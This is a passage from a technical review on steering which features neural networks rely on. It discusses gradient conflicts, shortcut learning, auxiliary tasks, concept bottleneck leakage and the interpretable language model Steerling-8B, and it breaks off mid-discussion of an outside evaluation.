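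*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) presents a method that removes only the conflicting part of a gradient. If g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−1, 2), their dot product is negative, so the method replaces the auxiliary gradient with (0, 2), which no longer works against the main task. It adjusts the main gradient in the same way because it is meant for settings where every task matters.

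Two unrelated gradients have a negative cosine about half the time, so the size of a conflict between tasks is more informative than how often it occurs. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write reports on medical images along with auxiliary clinical tasks, and treats a negative cosine 53.8% of the time as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict, although that rate is close to what unrelated gradients would produce. According to *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), comparing gradients is meaningful only if the tasks share training examples. Otherwise a difference between gradients may reflect a difference between datasets. With shared examples, gradient similarity predicted the benefit of joint training fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but in common benchmarks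 less than 5% of the examples overlap.

These methods have a more basic limitation as a way to control reliance. They measure whether the auxiliary task helps lower the main training loss, and a shortcut lowers that loss too. An auxiliary gradient that weakened a useful shortcut would raise the main training loss, so its cosine with the main gradient would be negative and the switch would discard the correction that the designers wanted.

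An auxiliary gradient perpendicular to the main one avoids this problem, because a small step along it leaves the main loss almost unchanged. It can therefore move the encoder between solutions that fit the main labels equally well. In *C2AL*, Cokbas, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the auxiliary gradient into parallel and perpendicular parts to explain why Meta's advertising models improved with extra heads that predicted clicks or purchases within particular groups of users. The extra heads changed the weights in the layer that combines features, but they improved the error measure for the targeted groups by only about a third of a percent at most.

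### A second task that changes nothing

Suppose a network must assign one of two equally common labels. Its input contains an intended feature that matches the label in 90% of training cases and a shortcut that matches it in 95%. The two features are independent given the label. An auxiliary head predicts the intended feature perfectly, so the encoder has learned it.

Write a for the intended feature and b for the shortcut, each +1 or −1 according to the label it points to. By Bayes' rule, each feature contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right. The best possible main head therefore computes

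score = ln(0.9/0.1) a + ln(0.95/0.05) b ≈ 2.20 a + 2.94 b

and chooses the label with the same sign as the score. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the shortcut decides every case in which the features disagree.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Share of training cases | Share once the shortcut stops tracking the label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 85.5% | 45% | Right |
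| Does not match | Matches the label | 9.5% | 5% | Right |
| Matches the label | Does not match | 4.5% | 45% | Wrong |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.5% | 5% | Wrong |

The network is right in 95% of training cases. When the shortcut matches the label only half the time, accuracy falls to 50%, although the intended feature alone would still give 90%. The auxiliary loss is zero throughout. Changing the intended feature so that it disagrees with the shortcut lowers the main head's confidence from 99.4% to 68% but never changes its answer.

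Raising λ does not make the main head ignore the shortcut. The auxiliary loss is already zero, so the combined loss is L_main + λ × 0, and the same parameters minimise it whether λ is 0.1 or 1,000. Ignoring the shortcut would raise the main loss. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averages 0.12 when the main head uses both features and 0.33 when it uses only the intended one. The auxiliary term cannot offset that increase because it is already at its minimum. Unlike reweighting the training cases, adding a prediction task does not change which main head is best.

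The result depends on the shortcut being the better predictor in training. If the percentages were reversed, the best main head would always follow the intended feature, with or without an auxiliary task. A second task can therefore matter only when training fails to reach the best solution or when the data do not determine which solution is best. Both are common in practice, because predictive value alone does not determine which features a network relies on.

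### Which feature the main head picks

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). A large patch of colour is more available than a faint outline. The paper shows that a network may prefer a less predictive feature because it is more available. According to its theory, this bias is inevitable for a network with one nonlinear hidden layer, but not for a linear network. The paper also found that commonly used image classifiers relied on unintended features more than the statistics of their training data justified.

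Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, link a feature's availability to how fast the network learns it. They use an approximation in which the network learns each feature independently and the remaining error on each shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the step size, t is the training time and κ measures how strongly the network responds to the feature. A feature with ten times the κ reaches the same relative error in a tenth of the time. A shortcut present in most training examples has a large κ, so the network learns it early. In the linear networks they analysed, the shortcut also kept a larger influence on the output after training. In image datasets with known shortcuts, they found that the shortcuts were more available than the intended features but predicted the labels less well.

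Learning a shortcut first also slows the learning of the intended feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* shows this in a setting where the label depends on two inputs together. During training, the network's response to a simpler shortcut grows exponentially, and the network comes to classify most examples confidently. Its errors on those examples are then close to zero, so the gradient provides little signal about the two inputs. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails. This happens even with enough data for a network to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

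The proof assumes that examples contradicting the shortcut become vanishingly rare. When their share is fixed instead, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the correct rule too but retains the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a different simplified model that a sufficiently strong shortcut is also faster to learn at the start of training.

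Theories differ on whether randomness in training reduces reliance on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the intended features. But the proof that a shortcut can suppress the correct rule applies to training on random batches. The two results depend on different assumptions and time scales, so a designer cannot count on random batches to remove a shortcut.

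The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

cost of describing the model + N × extra cost per label

where N is the number of training examples and the extra cost is lower for a more accurate model. Suppose a model that uses the intended feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one that uses a shortcut, but saves 0.1 bits per label. The shortcut then gives the shorter description up to 20,000 examples, and the intended feature does so beyond that.

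More data can also have the opposite effect. If the most accurate model depends on a complicated clue about where each example came from, a small dataset may not justify the added complexity of learning the clue, while a large one will. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits, with the digit's colour as a simple shortcut and small watermarks as a complicated one. The networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. In the 90% and 95% example, more data would not lead the network away from the shortcut, because the most accurate model uses it.

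If this account is right, an auxiliary task could make the intended feature easier to use. The encoder would already compute the feature for the auxiliary head, so the main head would only have to give it weight. The auxiliary task might also keep the encoder learning the intended feature after the shortcut has removed most of the main task's error, because the auxiliary error would still be large.

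A feature with its own output head can still be less prominent in the network than other features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks with one output for an easy feature, the value of a single input, and another for a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks predicted both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last layer before the outputs. Its share kept growing while the network learned the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. So even when a network performs the auxiliary task perfectly, the shortcut may be easier for the main head to pick up than the intended feature.

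### When a second task does shift reliance

A second task is most likely to change which feature a model relies on when the main task has few examples. In the 90% and 95% example, the intended feature and the shortcut point to the same label in 86% of cases. With ten training examples, there is a 22% chance that they never disagree, and with 100 examples the chance is less than one in a million. If they never disagree, the training data can't show which is the better predictor. Which feature the network uses then depends on its built-in preferences, which an auxiliary task can change.

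Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived this preference for simple two-layer networks. They assumed that, among all the solutions that fit both tasks' training data exactly, training finds the one with the smallest parameters. For a linear network, this solution minimises

2 Σ √(b_aux² + b_main²)

where the sum runs over the features, and b_aux and b_main are the weights that the two tasks give to each feature. Suppose the main task needs to give some feature a weight of 0.5. If the auxiliary task does not use that feature, the penalty rises by 1. If the auxiliary task already gives it a weight of 1, the penalty rises from 2 to 2.24, or by about a quarter as much. The network therefore prefers features that both tasks can use. It also prefers to use few new features. In a linear network of this kind the weights determine directly how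 much the output depends on each feature, so here a second task does change reliance. But the preference only selects among solutions that fit the data, and cannot override data that favour the shortcut.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. When the two tasks shared features, joint training needed fewer main-task examples than training on the main task alone. But when the features were similar but not identical, joint training of a nonlinear network helped only if main-task examples were scarce. Training on the auxiliary task first worked better, because the network could adapt the old features to the main task. This matters for designers because a label such as the outline of the lungs is related to signs of pneumonia but not identical to them.

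Lippl and Lindsey also trained larger networks to tell two categories of photograph apart, with classifying 98 other categories as the auxiliary task. Joint training improved accuracy for a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, but did not similarly help a vision transformer, a newer design. These tests measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so they do not show whether the larger networks relied on different features.

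Limited capacity can also help. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) used an auxiliary task that needs no extra labels, reconstructing inputs from noisy copies. They began with artificial data containing one core feature and one spurious feature, which agreed in 900 of 1,000 training examples. The core feature varied more within each class, with a variance of 0.6 against 0.1, so an ordinary classifier relied more on the spurious one. Reconstruction gives more weight to the feature that varies more, because the noise obscures a smaller share of its variation. The paper's formula gives optimal reconstruction weights of 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one.

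The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst. They also limited the total size of the weights in the shared layer.

| Limit on the shared layer | Main task alone | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (0.1) | 64.15% | 94.02% |
| Loose (10) | 48.30% | 0.0% |

The same auxiliary task can help or fail depending on a weight limit elsewhere in the network. When the limit was tight, the two features competed for a small total weight, and reconstruction favored the core feature. When the limit was loose, the shared layer had room for both features, so the main head could keep using the spurious one. The encoder in the 90% and 95% example also has room for both.

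Kulkarni and colleagues then tested real images and text. They trained pretrained networks to fill in hidden patches or words alongside the main task, with a penalty on the size of the shared representation. In Waterbirds, the set of bird images with land and water backgrounds, the shortcut is the background. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the shortcut is words such as "not". In CivilComments, where a model detects abusive comments, it is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels only to choose among trained models.

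| Training method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task alone | 85.4% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Count earlier mistakes more in a second run | 85.9% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Auxiliary task and size penalty | 87.5% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Use group labels throughout training | 93.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Adding both the auxiliary task and the penalty improved on the main task alone in all three datasets. On Waterbirds, however, the gain was 2.1 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 2.7 across seeds. The penalty accounted for part of the Waterbirds gain, since adding only the penalty gave 86.4%, while adding only the auxiliary task gave 85.3%. The 6.9-point gain on CivilComments is clearer, although the figure for the main task alone comes from another team's experiments. Methods that used group labels throughout training still did much better on two of the three datasets.

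Higher worst-group accuracy suggests that the networks relied less on the shortcuts, but it could also mean that they recognised the intended features better while relying on the shortcuts as much as before. Changing only the background could have separated these explanations, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not run that test.

The benefit also depended on pretraining. When the researchers trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch and chose among them without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 4.5% with the main task alone and 1.7% with the auxiliary task and penalty. They suggest that the networks could not learn to fill in missing patches from so few images, so the auxiliary task produced no useful features.

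A second task can also help when the main labels would not lead the network to learn the intended feature at all. Caruana calls this eavesdropping. It would apply to Kirichenko and colleagues' network, which largely lost information about the photographed cars and trucks when handwritten digits predicted the label perfectly. An auxiliary head trained to recognise the vehicles would have pushed the encoder to keep that information, but the main loss would still not have pushed the main head to switch from the digits. A second task of this kind makes reliance on the intended feature possible, for instance if someone later retrains the main head on better data.

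### After the auxiliary loss is gone

Training often continues after designers remove an auxiliary task, and a feature that the task added may then fade. This is also a concern when developers install features in language models. A small experiment tested whether such a feature persists, using Domineering, a board game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. The experimenter trained a small network to play on a 16 × 16 board while also predicting, for each of 16 sectors, how many more vertical than horizontal moves were possible. The experimenter then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one, which was trained on the game without the auxiliary loss.

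After training, a probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variance in the sector counts, compared with 28% for a large network that started from random parameters. A large network built around a small one that had never learned the sector task did slightly worse than the random start, so copying a trained network does not explain the difference by itself. But these are averages over only three seeds, and the gap was still shrinking. One curve fitted to the decline levelled off above zero, but another gave no clear sign that any gap would last.

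The experiment tested only whether the network encoded the sector information. The experimenter did not change that information inside the network to see whether the network's choice of moves changed, so the remaining five points could reflect a feature that the network no longer used.

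## Forcing predictions through named concepts

When a model is trained on a second prediction task, its main head can still ignore the features that the task adds. A concept bottleneck prevents this by making the network first predict concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. These predictions usually carry information beyond the named concepts, so designers can't fully control what the model relies on by choosing its concepts.

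### Concepts first, then the answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and tested it systematically. An encoder g turns an image x into a short list of numbers, one for each concept. A head f computes the answer from these numbers, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires images labelled with both the concepts, c, and the answer, y. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

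| Scheme | Loss for the encoder g | Loss for the head f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_concept(g(x), c) | L_task(f(c), y), with the true concepts as input |
| Sequential | L_concept(g(x), c) | L_task(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_concept(g(x), c) | The same combined loss |

Joint training has the same form as multitask learning, except that the main head takes only the concept predictions as input. The scheme approaches ordinary training as λ goes to zero and the sequential scheme as λ grows.

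One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, are ones radiologists use to assign the grade. The other task was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the knees and the share of wrong answers for the birds.

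| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a second task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The multitask network made the fewest errors on the bird task, but editing its concept predictions would not change its answers, because its main head does not take them as input.

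In a bottleneck, such an edit does change the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects the model by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck did best with all ten corrected, since its head had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others. Corrections also helped on the birds, but the gain was large only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. The bird results are optimistic because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote.

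Corrections did not always help. When the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee data, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error. The slots no longer represented the concepts closely enough for the head to use the true values. The researchers chose 0.01 for the bird data, so a weight that suits one dataset can be far too low for another. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same two weights, also reports that its results depend heavily on this choice. On the knee data, corrections also worked less well with a linear head than with a nonlinear one, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand.

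These corrections change the model's internal values, so they show that the answer depends on the slots, but not that each slot depends on its concept in the image. Koh and colleagues came closer to testing the whole path from image to answer by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds among the species for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the three bottleneck models got between 48.2% and 49.6% wrong.

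Bottlenecks can help here because many species share a wing colour, so each wing colour appears against many backgrounds in training. The background therefore predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. This advantage depends on the choice of concepts, as Koh and colleagues stress. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, for instance, a network could predict an enlarged heart partly by recognising the hospital. A bottleneck using that concept would still rely on the hospital, even though the concept is labelled as a medical finding. Whether a network reads a concept from the right part of the image is a separate question, which supervising the input addresses more directly.

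### How a slot comes to hold more than its concept

The concept loss rewards a slot for predicting its concept, but no term in the loss penalizes the slot for also holding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a slot could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss. Leakage is information about the answer that passes through a concept's slot but is not part of the concept.

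Leakage can defeat a bottleneck. In the earlier example, the intended feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 95% of the time. Suppose the intended feature is now the network's only concept. If the concept's slot could hold only 0 or 1, the best head would follow it and be right 90% of the time, whether or not the shortcut still worked. But the slot usually holds a probability, which can take any value in between and so can also carry information about the shortcut.

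| Intended feature | Answer the shortcut points to | Value in the slot | Answer of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.999 | Yes |
| Present | No | 0.99 | No |
| Absent | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| Absent | No | 0.001 | No |

The slot's rounded value always matches the concept. But a nonlinear head can distinguish the four values and use the shortcut, which gives 95% accuracy in training and 50% once the shortcut stops working.

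Joint training favors this arrangement because access to both features lowers the average main loss from 0.33 to 0.12, while the small differences in the slot raise the concept loss from zero to only about 0.002. Leaking therefore lowers the combined loss unless λ exceeds about 90. Slot values even closer to 0 and 1 would raise the concept loss even less, so in principle no λ rules out leakage.

Sequential training removes this incentive because the encoder is finished before the main task begins, but it does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a bottleneck to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true labels carried no information about the answer.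 Without leakage, the head should have been right half the time, but it reached 69%.

The encoder had learned to give every image a low probability of being a four, but the exact value depended on how far the image lay from the encoder's boundary between fours and other digits. That distance was related to other properties of the digit, and the head learned to use it. A designer who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the two concepts were relevant to the task.

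Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They gave the network slots for only two. The true values of those two properties determine the answer when they agree but give no information about it when they differ, so the best possible AUROC using only those values is 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999. Each of its two slots also predicted the missing property with an AUROC of about 0.75.

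Adding a third slot without a concept label did not solve the problem. The network did not consistently use it for the missing property and sometimes stored information about the other two in it. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but one could still predict a concept from representations assigned to others, because zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship.

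Using many concepts can also let through information that their names don't describe. A concept that only records which side of an arbitrary boundary an image falls on reveals little by itself, but a large number of such concepts can locate the image quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random concepts, rounded to yes or no, captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related result for unrounded scores: if a linear classifier can separate the classes using a representation of d numbers, then with high probability it can still do so using a number of random concepts proportional to d. High accuracy in a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that their names describe what the model uses.

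### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the surplus:

Λ = max(0, accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts)

For the odd and even digits, Λ is 19 percentage points. The measure can miss leakage in a model that predicts its concepts badly, because the errors may cancel the surplus. It also does not apply to models with a deliberate side channel, a path from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts.

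Parisini and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that examines each slot separately. It uses mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives the score for concept i as

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is its true value and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The overall score is the average across concepts. A companion score measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

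*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs, with one training run each. For leakage about the answer, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that represents each concept by a longer list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based version, which rates how well a possible answer fits the image and the concepts, had the lowest score, 0.002. But that model predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information about the answer. A model can therefore score low while barely relying on its concepts. The score also measures one slot at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when the head combines several slots.

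Two tests in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) look at the whole model instead. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images, as Caruana did with auxiliary labels, and retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their overall statistics but carry no information about any particular image, so accuracy above chance must come from other information. The other test gives the trained model all the true concepts. If accuracy drops, the head was probably using information that the true values lack. A model whose concepts had no human labels leaked strongly in these tests, because its head predicted the answer from the exact strengths of the concept scores.

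### A bottleneck with too few concepts

Almudévar and colleagues built a test in which the concepts deliberately gave too little information for the task. They used MPI3D, an image collection in which seven properties vary in a controlled way. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were the object's colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. They kept only images in which these four concepts and the object's horizontal position together determined the shape. A model could always be right if it also used the position, but would often have to guess if it used only the concepts.

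They then measured how much information the slots contained about the horizontal position beyond what was in the true concepts. They trained one classifier to predict the position from the concepts alone and another to predict it from the concepts and slots together. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty from adding the slots, as a share of the total uncertainty about the position.

| Model | Position information in the slots | Accuracy for shape |
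|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 25.2% | 99.9% |
| Autoregressive bottleneck | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 24.3% | 24.2% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

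Every bottleneck predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so checking concept accuracy would not have exposed the difference. The three approaches that effectively stopped the head from using the position all reached about 24% task accuracy, which suggests the chosen concepts support little more than that. Most of the standard bottleneck's task accuracy must have come from leakage.

The autoregressive and stochastic versions show why testing whether a model encodes a feature is separate from testing whether it relies on it. Their representations revealed about as much about the position as those of the standard bottleneck. But their heads received only concept values rounded to yes or no, so the position could not influence the answer. Restricting what reached the head was enough to control reliance.

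The minimal bottleneck, which Almudévar and colleagues propose, removes the information from the slots themselves. Its loss adds a third term:

L = L_task + β Σ L_concept,j + γ Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the value in the slot for concept j, and tⱼ is a target that depends only on the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each slot.

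The penalty and the noise together reduce leakage. In the example with the 95% shortcut, leakage depended on the slot taking four distinct values. The penalty pulls the two values for "present" towards the same target, and the noise makes any small remaining difference hard to read. Almudévar and colleagues derive the squared distance, up to a constant factor, from an upper bound on the information that a slot holds about the image beyond its concept. A larger γ therefore acts directly on leakage, unlike a larger λ.

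Accuracy fell most on MPI3D because the concepts were so uninformative. The penalty also had its clearest effect on MPI3D and another artificial dataset. Its complete removal of information about attributes outside the concept set on MPI3D is a best case, since it removed much less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, the strongest penalty reduced the measured information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. On the bird photographs, the measured information fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

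Minimal bottlenecks made corrections more reliable. To correct a concept in a standard bottleneck, researchers typically set its slot to a very high or very low value from the training data, which overwrites anything else the slot held. On photographs, correcting several concepts this way sometimes increased the error. In a minimal bottleneck, the slot already has a target value for each answer, so researchers can insert that value with less risk of deleting something the head needs. With weak and medium penalties, the minimal bottleneck gave the largest gains when researchers corrected only some concepts. A stronger penalty helped more when they corrected many. On a collection of animal photographs where every model leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all the methods. On MPI3D, corrections changed little because the true colours and sizes barely help predict shape.

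### What each remedy closes

The remedies differ in where they act, and some of them were never designed to stop leakage.

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | Rounds each prediction to yes or no before the head reads it | Wrong predictions can carry information, as can large sets of concepts | Accuracy falls towards what the concepts support |
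| Concept embeddings | Give each concept a list of numbers in place of one | More than before, since each slot has more room | Little or no accuracy, but less control |
| Autoregressive and stochastic versions | Round the concepts, but also model how they depend on each other | The representation still holds other information, though the head cannot read it directly | The same loss of accuracy on MPI3D |
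| Minimal bottleneck | Penalises anything in a slot beyond its concept | Some information, especially in photographs | Lower accuracy and another weight to tune |
| Latent class model | Models which concepts tend to occur together | No sign of leakage in two tests | Needs concept labels, and the concepts must suffice for the task |
| Hierarchy of concepts | Splits the decision into steps with few concepts each | Less through random concepts, but some can remain | Needs a suitable sequence of decisions |

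Hard concepts prevent leakage completely in the four-value example, because the head receives only two values. They also discard the model's uncertainty, so the head receives the same value for an X-ray that probably shows a bone spur as for one that certainly does. Modelling the dependencies between concepts recovers part of this loss and lets a correction to one concept improve the predictions of others. It could in principle also introduce a new form of leakage, so *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested its own design for this.

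Concept embeddings were an attempt to recover the accuracy that a narrow bottleneck loses, and on MPI3D they carried more information about the position than an ordinary network did. A hierarchy makes each decision depend on few concepts. In *Concept Flow Models*, a tree with m decision points needs about m times as many random concepts as a flat bottleneck to keep all the classes separable. This makes meaningless concepts less useful, but a meaningful concept's slot can still carry extra information.

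None of the remedies can supply a missing concept. If the true concepts determine the answer in only a quarter of cases, a model that relies on nothing else must guess in the rest. The designer then has to find more concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let the model use other information.

### When leakage may be worth having

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that letting a model use information beyond its named concepts can be the right choice, and that designers should control this leakage instead of eliminating it. Concept labels are expensive, and designers rarely know in advance every concept a task will need. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the concepts it has.

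Leakage counts as benign on this account if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concepts leave out about the answer, and the part of the representation that encodes each concept must be separate from the rest, so that people can still correct it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the model's answers after every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_task(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

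The notation C := c means that training replaces every predicted concept with the true one and leaves the other information in place. The head then learns to use correct concepts when it receives them. In independent training, the extreme case, the head learns only from true concepts.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabeled slots and a strong weight on L_int. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost as well (an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939). Its accuracy also rose when the researcher corrected its concept predictions, while the same design without L_int hardly responded to corrections. Even a network with no concept loss began to respond to corrections when trained with L_int, and the slots assigned to the concepts came to predict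 them with an average AUROC of 0.81.

This disproves the general claim that a leaky model cannot respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga explains the result by saying that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training repeatedly writes the true concepts into certain slots, the simplest head will read them from those slots. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

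Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' linear heads. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different seeds. Without L_int, only 2.0 were the same. So L_int did make the head give concepts a similar role. But the two models may still rely on different information, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and the 26-point gain in accuracy shows that the additional slots changed many answers.

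L_int is difficult to use for controlling reliance because it rewards any information that predicts the label in training, including a shortcut. In the 90% and 95% example, suppose the concept slot always holds the intended feature and an additional slot holds the shortcut. Setting the concept to its true value changes nothing, because it is already correct. The head that minimises L_int still follows the shortcut whenever it disagrees with the concept, so correcting a wrong concept would not change the head's answer.

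Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts and may make corrections less effective after a distribution shift, but sets these concerns aside because other neural networks have the same problem. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate model that also accepts advice from an expert. If the aim is to stop the model from relying on a hospital's scanner as a shortcut, a bottleneck with the same problem as ordinary networks has not achieved it. Leakage is easier to justify when the designer has good reason to think the missing information is legitimate, for instance because the concepts omit scales and the background does not vary with the species.

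### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model writes about almost anything, so no short list of concepts could support its predictions. Sun and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to large language models in 2025. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a much larger attempt, the eight-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tone. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

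h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, each weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over about three times as many concepts, which have no labels or names. The residual, ε, is whatever the other two parts leave out. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

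This is a looser constraint than the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues. The residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original state, and the split alone doesn't withhold any information from the output layer. The restriction has to come from training, which randomly drops parts of the residual to discourage the model from depending on it, and penalises linear dependence between the known and unknown parts. Training also replaces the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, every time at first and then gradually less often until the rate reaches half. This limits how much the model can gain by hiding information in the predictions.

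Madsen and colleagues measured how much of the output came from the concepts by comparing the sizes of the three contributions:

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

where w holds the output layer's weights for a token. The result rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining and stood at 0.876 after a second, shorter stage of training. This does not mean that named concepts explain 88% of its predictions, because the measure counts the unknown part as well. A model that used only unnamed concepts could score just as high. Removing the residual would raise the score to 1 automatically, but in a smaller trial it reduced the model's capabilities so much that the researchers kept it.

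The loss in capability was otherwise moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the concept measures generally improved with more training computation. But in the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, the dependence between its known and unknown parts rose sharply, which had not happened in the smaller trials. Madsen and colleagues attribute this rise to a schedule that hid too much of the input text and to the growing use of predicted concepts in place of labelled ones.

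Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people could steer the pretrained model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for its quality. Across 72 concepts, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, did not become active at any steering strength. They attribute this to the model not having seen such edits during pretraining, and they added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

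An outside test gave weaker results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to identify medical messages that needed urgent attention. Of 132 urgent cases written by a physician, the model caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed cases of the same kind and set those concepts to fixed values.

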